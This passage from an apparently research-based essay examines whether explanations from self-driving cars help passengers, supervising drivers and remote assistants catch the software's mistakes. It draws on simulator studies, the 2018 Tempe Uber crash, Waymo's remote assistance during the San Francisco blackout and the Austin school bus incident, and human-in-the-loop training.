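| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Frequent mistakes made people significantly more anxious. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to check that the car was making the right decisions. People felt about equally safe with vague messages and with specific ones that were mostly accurate, but the preprint's abstract says that vague explanations made people feel less safe. The journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (2025), concludes only that vague explanations didn't make passengers feel safer.

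Passengers' wish to take over is harder to interpret. An earlier paper by the same group, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), gives the same scores for the first two drives and reports that specific explanations increased this wish. But in the analysis of all three drives, the only significant difference was between the vague messages and those with frequent errors. Passengers couldn't take control, so the ratings don't show whether they would have done so, or whether they would have picked a sensible moment.

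The anxiety was unnecessary in the simulator, because Omeiza and colleagues made sure that the errors never affected the driving. On a real street, passengers would have good reason to worry about a car that mislabels half of what it mentions. The vague messages would have been the same no matter how often the car mistook a motorbike for a bicycle or misread a traffic light's colour. A manufacturer that wanted calmer passengers could therefore make its messages vaguer instead of improving its software. The messages might not even need to be informative, since the 2023 paper cites evidence that explanations with no helpful content also have positive effects on people.

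Passengers in these drives could notice the mistakes by looking out of the window. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) used similar errors. In its mildest error condition, the car correctly announced that it was braking but gave a cyclist as the reason when a pedestrian was crossing. In the worst, it also misstated its own manoeuvre. But passengers would not detect the brake-light policy's false message, "Slowing: van hides crosswalk", by looking at the street, because the van and the crosswalk are both there.

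*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) surveyed 206 licensed drivers about transparency and control. Participants looked at computer-generated scenes and imagined sitting in the driver's seat, with either a little or a lot of information on the dashboard. In one scene, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school hidden behind trees came into view. Participants said what they would do, from letting the car continue to taking over, and rated their trust.

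People who trusted the car more also accepted more automation (a correlation of 0.58). Trust in one scene correlated about as strongly with trust in a very different scene, but the amount of automation people accepted in one scene did not correlate with the amount they accepted in the other. Trust therefore seems to depend partly on the person, which makes it a doubtful measure of whether a particular explanation worked. Tanevska and colleagues also conclude that the amount of information influenced trust, but they report no test of that effect in their preliminary analysis. In an earlier workshop, some of their participants wanted to hear from the car only in emergencies, while others wanted to see everything it was processing.

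### Timing, detail and medium

People generally prefer an explanation just before the car acts to one afterwards, and explanations in risky moments to a constant stream, according to studies reviewed in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024). Constant messages can overload drivers and distract them from the road. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving clips, to find out which moments call for one.

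Drivers have the least time to listen at risky moments. If "Keeping speed because the road is clear" takes three seconds to say, a driver travelling at 50 km/h, 28 metres from the hidden crosswalk, would pass it before the sentence ended. Kim and colleagues propose using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation. This method works only for risks the software recognises, and the brake-light policy's software might rate the street near the van as safe.

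*When2Talk* (2026) reports in a review of earlier work that giving the reason for an action can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review, found that contrastive explanations improved understanding the most. For example, a car that slows near a van could explain why it slowed rather than kept its speed. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), an online study with 340 participants, explanations based on situational awareness helped people orient themselves in an unexpected situation and judge the car's behaviour accurately. They also increased trust, but *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations have not consistently made people trust or prefer automated cars.

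Speech leaves a driver's eyes free. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* (2023), spoken explanations generally led to better takeovers than dashboard messages or coloured light. *When2Talk* reports that speech can also make a car seem more human and raise trust in it. A pleasant voice could have this effect whatever it said, so higher trust doesn't show that the listener understood the explanation.

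*Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving* (2024) studies an AI coach that teaches performance driving. It compares visual with spoken instructions, each combined with reasons. The researchers measured learners' speed, acceleration and driving time separately from their trust, confidence and mental workload, so they could detect cases where learners trusted the coach but drove no faster.

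### Choosing a format for the road

The exact scores from the games probably won't carry over to driving. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man survey typically spent 14 minutes on the instructions and 16 questions, or just under a minute per question, while a supervising driver has a few seconds at most. The survey also listed the four possible goals. A driver has no such list, so she would have to think of an explanation like "the car is responding to brake lights" herself.

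People may well be more likely to assume human reasons behind a self-driving car's actions than behind a game agent's, because drivers know why they would slow near a parked van, while few people have firm views about why a game agent attacks one fort and not another. If the car's explanation highlights the van or gives a vague message, a driver will probably take it as confirmation that the car slowed for the same reason she would. But an owner spends months with the same car and could learn how it behaves, though a software update may suddenly change that behavior.

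The gap between liking an explanation and learning from it does seem likely to carry over. It appeared with maps, sentences and forecasts in Ms. Pac-Man and with summaries of robot teams. Towers and colleagues point to similar findings in two other studies, including the one by Septon and colleagues on policy summaries and reward breakdowns. However, the answers about rescue robots improved both predictions and ratings. Researchers therefore have to measure both to know whether they agree.

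The evidence supports different formats for different people:

| Format | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situations | Engineers and regulators, or drivers before a trip | Two policies can look alike in every clip |
| Reward bars and forecasts | Engineers with minutes for each decision | Overload, and no sign of which inputs mattered |
| Saliency maps | Engineers who can rerun the scene | Viewers supply their own reason for the highlighting |
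| Answers to specific questions | Engineers, and perhaps remote assistants | People have to know what to ask |
| Display of detected objects | Passengers, and drivers who can compare it with the road | No information about how the planner will respond |
| Short spoken reasons | Passengers, and drivers if the message comes early enough | A false reason can sound as good as a true one |

The most useful explanation for a supervising driver may be one she gets before setting off, such as a few clips of the car failing to slow at hidden crosswalks when no other car is braking. She would have time to think about the clips and only a short message to remember. A manufacturer could test this by showing drivers video of a new street with a hidden crosswalk, stopping it before the car reaches the crosswalk, and asking what the car will do next. Asking whether they liked the clips would be easier,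 but it wouldn't show whether they had learned to expect the failure.

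## Whether explanations help drivers step in

A driver who has learned that the car ignores hidden crosswalks still has to brake before it reaches one. Premise 5 is that people who predict the car better will also intervene better. To test this at the wheel, researchers have to let the automation make mistakes and record how drivers respond. Most studies of explanations in cars instead measure trust, comfort, or how people drive when the automation works.

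### Relying on the car at the right times

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting its action when it is wrong, and underreliance means overriding it when it is right.

In an invented example, a driver supervises a car through 100 difficult situations, and the car makes a mistake in 10 of them. An explanation could change her behaviour in very different ways:

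| Driver | Mistakes corrected (of 10) | Needless interventions (of 90) | Situations handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Explanation makes her nervous | 8 | 72 | 26 |
| Explanation shows her when the car is wrong | 8 | 4 | 94 |

The two explanations would look equally good in a study that counted only corrected mistakes. But the nervous driver steps in 80% of the time whether the car is right or wrong, so she has learned nothing about when the car fails. Without an explanation, she was three times as likely to step in when the car was wrong as when it was right (30% against 10%).

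The last column can mislead too. A driver who never touched the controls would score 90, better than the driver without an explanation, but would let all ten mistakes through. The nervous driver corrects five more mistakes than the driver without an explanation, but also makes 63 more needless interventions. She is therefore the safer of the two if an uncorrected mistake does at least 13 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That may well be true at a hidden crosswalk, but automation is of little use to her if she overrides it four times in five.

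A driver can also step in at the right moment but do it badly. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes takeover time from takeover quality. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first input. Researchers judge takeover quality by measures such as how close the car came to a collision, how hard it accelerated or braked, and how far it strayed from an ideal path.

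### What the car is doing and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

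The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The messages made a significant difference to only one, the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. When the message left out what the car was doing, giving the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they took less care with the steering.

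That is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. An effect this large would appear by chance about 1% of the time on any one measure, but about 6% of the time on at least one of six independent measures.

Drivers preferred to hear only the reason. They felt worst about the combined message, even though the group that heard it stayed on the road best. As in the studies of comprehension, people's preferences did not reliably predict what helped them.

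Research on explanations in cars often starts from this experiment, but its result concerns how well people steer while a working system brakes for them. The students never had to notice that the automatic braking had failed or was about to brake unnecessarily, so the experiment doesn't test premise 5.

### Effects on trust

Explanations can certainly change trust. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that they raised it only when the car gave them before acting, as DBusiness reports. *What Did My Car Say?* measured the effect of getting them wrong. In this online study, 232 people watched videos of simulated drives, each in three versions. The car drove identically and lawfully every time, and only its explanation changed. Viewers rated most of their reactions from 0 to 10:

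| Reaction | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and wrong manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Viewers rated the driving itself lower, although it hadn't changed. When the car misdescribed its manoeuvre, their confidence fell further if the announced manoeuvre would have caused a crash.

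Such doubts would be reasonable on a real road, but the car in the videos never made a driving mistake, so every viewer who switched from relying on it to taking control chose to intervene needlessly. The study therefore can't show whether wrong explanations would also have made people quicker to correct real mistakes. The viewers also had no steering wheel, so the study didn't test actual takeovers.

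The viewers could also see that the explanations were wrong. People who can't easily check an explanation may react in the opposite way. *What Did My Car Say?* cites earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system anyway. A driver given the brake-light policy's false message about the crosswalk couldn't easily check it either.

*What were they thinking?*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison study, examined drivers who took control in a simulator without being asked to. These drivers reported lower trust, looked more at the control for switching off the automation, and showed less activity in four brain regions. The low trust may have been a cause of the takeovers or a result of them. The researchers couldn't use the gaze and brain data to predict who would take over, and they haven't yet tested whether information given before the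 drive changes the decision to take over.

Even if distrust does cause takeovers, an explanation that lowers trust in all situations makes drivers nervous and prone to needless interventions. One that raises trust in all situations reduces those interventions but also lets more of the car's mistakes through. Researchers can't distinguish either effect from calibrated reliance using a trust rating taken at the end of a drive. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, adds that trust is separate from readiness, since drivers may be able or unable to take over whether or not they trust the car.

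### Time and attention

Fallback drivers in Level 3 cars have several seconds to take over after a request, which leaves some time for an explanation. Gomaa and colleagues gave people who were typing or searching a screen in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. A second experiment compared warnings in the driver's line of sight with warnings on a tablet beside the wheel. The two experiments had 66 participants in total.

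Based on these results, the team recommends adapting the warning to the situation. For a takeover without immediate danger in a complex environment, they suggest more lead time and a display in the driver's line of sight. For a hazard in a simple environment, they suggest less lead time and the lower display. They also cite a study in which drivers responded quickly to urgent warnings on straight roads, but responded more slowly to them than to non-urgent warnings on bends.

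These experiments concern when and where to warn a driver, and do not show whether knowing the reason for the warning helps her. The finding that spoken explanations work better than visual ones for takeovers does not show this either, because it compares how explanations are delivered rather than their content.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, looked at the decision itself. Drivers in a simulator received a suggestion from the car, such as whether to avoid another vehicle, and knew how often its suggestions were right. The researchers had asked 315 other people how much they would gain or lose from each outcome. In simplified form, the value of a choice is

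value = p × (gain if the car's suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (gain if it is wrong)

where p is the accuracy of the car's suggestions.

Suppose the car near the van suggests keeping its speed. Following the suggestion is worth +1 if it is right, for the time saved, and −10 if it is wrong. Braking is worth −1 if the suggestion is right and +10 if it is wrong. If the probability p that the suggestion is right is 0.9, the expected value of following it is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and that of braking is +0.1, so the driver should brake. If p is 0.95, the expected value of following it is 0.45, so she should keep her speed.

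The 54 drivers who had more than about 3.5 seconds came close to the choices with the highest value. In an experiment with less time, another 54 drivers tended to make the cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. Zhang and colleagues call this a departure from the best decision, but they judge decisions by how drivers value the outcomes, which isn't the same as safety. At the hidden crosswalk, for example, braking regardless of the car's advice would be an excellent response.

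Near the van, the driver has only about two seconds, so she probably won't weigh up a reason given then. If the result for suggestions also holds for reasons, an explanation at that moment would work mainly as an alarm, and "Brake!" would be a better alarm.

Longer exchanges can also make a takeover harder. Feng imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that she understands the road, or only that she did as the car asked. A follow-up question could show which, but it would take time and attention that she needs for the takeover. Feng also warns that drivers can rate takeover information more highly without becoming any more aware of their surroundings.

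### What the safety driver in Tempe could have seen

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

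| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg; labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; still outside the path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle; still outside the path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
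| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the path; holds off emergency braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software did not use Herzberg's earlier positions, so it treated her as a stationary object or as traffic that would continue along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

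The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In the video from the car, Herzberg becomes visible only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than it appears in the video.

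The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second and needed about 22 metres to stop with the braking that police judged possible on that road. If an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 30 metres before braking begins. To stop in time, the operator would have had to recognise the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking later would still have made the collision less severe. Even if she had recognised the danger in time, she could have chosen the wrong response. In an earlier incident, another Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

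The tablet beside the wheel displayed the route and the car's movement. If it had also faithfully displayed the software's reasons, it would have labelled the object ahead variously as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and shown it outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. An operator looking at the tablet would have had less reason to brake than one looking through the windscreen. An engineer might have recognised the changing labels as a fault, but probably not within four seconds while supervising a car.

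A plain alarm would have been more useful. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Without any help from the driver, the braking avoided a collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

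An explanation before the shift might have worked better than one on the tablet. Uber could have warned its operators that the software didn't expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and that it would wait one second before alerting them in an emergency. But the NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that develops when a system nearly always works. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, and after that many trips, knowing about a rare fault may not be enough to keep someone watching the road.

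The investigators put more weight on supervision of the operator. Uber had stopped using a second employee in each car and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. After the crash it brought back the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time. Its engineers also made the software keep an object's history when the object's label changes. They needed the detailed record of what the software had computed to make that repair, but it would not have helped an operator who was watching her phone.

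### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments outside driving can separate prediction from performance more clearly. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) used the building game Minecraft, where a person built a house while a software-controlled partner gathered and crafted materials. In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions whenever the recording paused. Showing them the partner's rules as a small decision tree helped them predict its behaviour. A short phrase describing the partner's current status helped them understand its decisions but didn't significantly improve their predictions.

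In the second experiment, 30 people built the house against the clock. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers call novices, finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations, and longer still when the display covered more of the partner's rules. Both groups nonetheless rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that gave no explanation.

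The display that improved prediction didn't improve performance, which counts against any simple version of premise 5. Paleja and colleagues think reading the explanations hurt the experts more than it helped them. Most drivers resemble the experts in that they already know how to do the task, and the car keeps moving while they read. But the partner in the game was designed to be helpful and had no dangerous fault. An explanation that exposed such a fault might have been worth the delay. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided people into them after seeing how fast each person could build alone.

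*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better. Explanations made no clear difference to these results.

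In the invented example, the driver without an explanation fits this pattern, because she and the car together handle 84 situations correctly, while the car alone would handle 90. But the meta-analysis mostly covers tasks in which a person receives advice and then decides, whereas a driver has to decide while the car is moving. Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare disasters, which are the main reason for having a supervising driver. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a person with an explanation must do better than the machine alone, but it doesn't show that drivers should stop supervising.

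Studies of overreliance help show why explanations have no consistent effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that people solving hard mazes with an AI's advice accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the advice easy to check. This benefit disappeared when the maze was easy enough to solve unaided or the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied on the AI less blindly when a correct answer earned them more money.

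Explanations seem to reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task yourself, and when people have the time and a reason to check. For example, a route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. Explanations tend to increase overreliance when they look equally convincing whether the system is right or wrong, because people then treat them as extra evidence that the system is right. These conditions come from comparing different experiments, and nobody has yet varied them all in a moving car.

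"Keep speed because the road is clear" does badly by this standard. To check it, the driver has to look for hazards, which she should be doing anyway, so it saves her no effort. It also reads the same whether or not the road is clear. A message such as "Hidden crosswalk ahead, car not slowing" would be far more useful, because it would appear only when something was wrong and would show her where to look. The software could produce it if it detected the crosswalk and compared the detection with the planned speed. But if that comparison were reliable enough to warn the driver, engineers could use it to make the car brake.

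## Remote assistants for driverless cars

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to warn. When its software has low confidence in what to do, the car can slow or stop and request help from a person in a distant office. That person usually has more time than a supervising driver but sees the street only through the car's sensors.

### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora's specialists can only give information or advice, and the truck acts on either only if it finds a safe way to do so.

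Waymo gives more detail in its own letter and in an earlier post, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). A request goes through five steps:

1. The software meets an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The request goes to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The assistant watches live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
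4. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, picks a lane for the car or proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now show, and follows or rejects it.

The software keeps control of the car throughout, and according to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. In one case the company describes, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

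Motional's and May Mobility's cars can propose a plan to a remote assistant, who approves it or suggests a different one. Zoox's assistants can see the car's planned actions.

### Advice and direct driving

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's service doesn't rely on remote drivers. Waymo does have a tool that lets a remote assistant prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

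Tesla allows its remote assistants to do more. According to its letter, they can nudge a driverless taxi forwards or backwards, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. An assistant who picks the path influences where the car goes, but the difference between advising and steering matters a lot when the connection is slow.

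Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, and another seven metres if the assistant then takes five seconds to answer. When an assistant gives advice, the time they need to understand the scene therefore matters much more than the network delay, and the car has to check the road again before it moves.

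Remote driving may become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. Some companies, including Tesla and Aurora, gave Markey no figures for their delays. Others reported averages ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Markey's staff found no research or federal standard on how much delay makes a remote assistant's advice unsafe.

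### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Those assistants hold Philippine driving licences and receive training on local road rules. A team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. The other six companies told Markey that all their assistants work in the United States.

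All seven refused to say how often assistants intervene, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the time assistants can spend on each ride. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly rides. So they can't be driving the cars for most of a trip. But the figures are consistent with almost any rate of help below that limit, from five 20-second answers on every ride to one answer in a hundred rides.

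### What the assistant needs to know

Suppose the van now stands in the traffic lane just before the crosswalk, and a driverless car has stopped behind it. A useful request would tell the assistant several things:

| Information | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Is the van parked? | The assistant knows where to look |
| The uncertainty | 60% parked, 40% waiting in traffic | A close call deserves a longer look |
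| The options | Wait, or pass on the left over the crosswalk | The assistant can check the crosswalk for people |
| The age of the picture | 0.25 seconds | The assistant can spot a frozen or delayed feed |

The third row is easy to leave out. If the car asks only whether the van is parked, an assistant can correctly answer "Yes" without realising that the car will then drive over a crosswalk that the van partly hides. Showing the assistant the car's plan solves that problem but makes it tempting to click "approve" without checking, a form of overreliance.

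Engineers can test a request for faithfulness more easily than they can test most explanations. They can replay the scene, answer "Yes" once and "No" once, and compare the car's two paths. If the paths are the same, the question had no bearing on the decision.

The companies' letters offer no evidence on whether the extra information would help assistants. Waymo says it measures how correct and how fast its assistants are, but none of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate or a comparison of different displays. The experiments on drivers and game players had mixed results. In the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, drivers made good use of a car's suggestions when they had more than about 3.5 seconds, and an assistant often has that long. But in the strategy game used by Anderson and colleagues, people who saw two kinds of explanation at once ran out of time more often.

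Waymo already trains assistants on recordings of real events, so it could run a suitable experiment with little new equipment. It could show half of the assistants the car's estimate and plan, include scenes in which the estimate is wrong, and compare the two groups' mistakes and answer times.

### A wrong answer to a clear question

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

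Markey's staff ask whether the assistant had an American licence or received outdated images. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. An ordinary network delay doesn't explain it either, since the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

Every company assured Markey that its cars ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for a path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. It is much less plausible when the answer settles the very thing the car was unsure about. The car could still treat the answer as evidence instead of a ruling. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability of active signals would be

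P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That figure is far too high for the car to drive past a school bus. The car could stay put and ask a second assistant. If that assistant independently answered "No", the figure would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The calculation works only if the assistants judge for themselves. An assistant who sees "90% active" on the screen may agree with it, which would have prevented this mistake but would leave the car's own errors uncorrected. A better design might collect the assistant's answer first and show the car's estimate only when the two differ.

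### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

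Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that, according to city officials, people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

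An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Twenty assistants who need 15 seconds per answer can handle 80 requests a minute. If 120 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. Cutting the answer time to ten seconds would raise capacity to 120 a minute and stop the queue growing. Clearer requests that shorten answer times therefore help most during a surge, provided they don't also lead to more wrong answers.

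Reducing the number of questions helps more. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask fewer questions there, and it has added an alert for sudden increases in questions. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The order of the answers matters too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the driverless taxis were blocking each other, so an operator might have to free particular cars first. An assistant who sees one car at a time can't work out that order, so someone has to see a map of the whole jam.

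### Cars that don't know they need help

Remote assistance helps only when the software detects that it is uncertain. The policy that slows for brake lights would never send a request at the hidden crosswalk, because it would detect nothing unusual there. Waymo's assistants don't watch cars that haven't requested help, so nobody would notice the fault until the car hit someone. Watching every car would hardly be practical, because there are about 43 cars for each assistant on duty and an assistant would have two seconds to react.

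Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) suggests that remote supervision may also not be enough when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

After a collision, a car can also act on an error before a person has checked the scene. Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian because it tried to pull over. Waymo says an alert should reach its assistants about 100 milliseconds after a collision, but its cars will pull over with or without an assistant's confirmation. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If someone may be under the car, waiting for a person to check seems the safer rule on a city street, but a car that waits in its lane on a motorway creates another danger.

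### The case for confidentiality

Waymo argues that disclosing how often its cars request help would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. It also considers the number uninformative, because its cars request help they may not need and usually resolve the question before an assistant answers. May Mobility says comparisons would be misleading because companies count remote assistance sessions differently. Nuro cites security and privacy as reasons not to disclose the figure.

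Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that companies don't disclose the numbers because doing so would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism.

A raw count could mislead, as the companies say, because a cautious car that asks often may be safer than one that rarely asks. The brake-light policy, for example, would score perfectly at the hidden crosswalk. That is a reason to publish better figures, such as the share of answers that changed the car's plan, the longest waits and the rate of wrong answers. Some disclosure is evidently possible. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6%. Waymo first claimed that its blackout figures were confidential, then released them voluntarily. It still claims confidentiality for its regular reports on stopped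 cars.

### Proposals for regulation

In March 2026 Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a planned bill with reporting duties and standards for assistants' location, qualifications and network delays. Cummings had also called for regulation after the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

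Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks early but let companies choose how to manage them. Solum (2026), in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, reproduces the abstract of Wansley's essay, which proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing. An auditor might, for example, slip recordings of school buses into the assistants' queue and count the wrong answers. A simulation could send hundreds of requests at once for help at traffic lights that have lost power, and geofencing could keep cars out of a blackout area. The audits and simulations would test the assistants and the software together, and a company could share the results with a regulator without publishing them.

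The industry prefers voluntary guidance. In August the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (2026) published recommendations on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, including advice on interface design and well-being. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo against the consortium's earlier guidance in 2025 and confirmed that the company's policies and practices complied, but the assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus in January 2026.

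## Explanations that help people correct a policy in training

Someone who corrects a policy during training can change how it behaves at every later obstacle of the same kind, while a remote assistant's answer helps one car past one obstacle. The person correcting the policy also sometimes has time to think. For both reasons, if explanations help overseers at all, they should help during training.

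### How a takeover teaches a policy

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced a method called HACO, in which a person at a steering wheel watches a policy drive in a simulator:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as keeping its speed.
2. The person lets it continue or takes over by pressing a paddle beside the wheel, then steers and brakes.
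3. During a takeover, the software records both the person's action and the one the policy proposed.
4. Training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the policy's.
5. The policy also receives a penalty for causing the takeover.
6. The updated policy drives on, and the cycle repeats.

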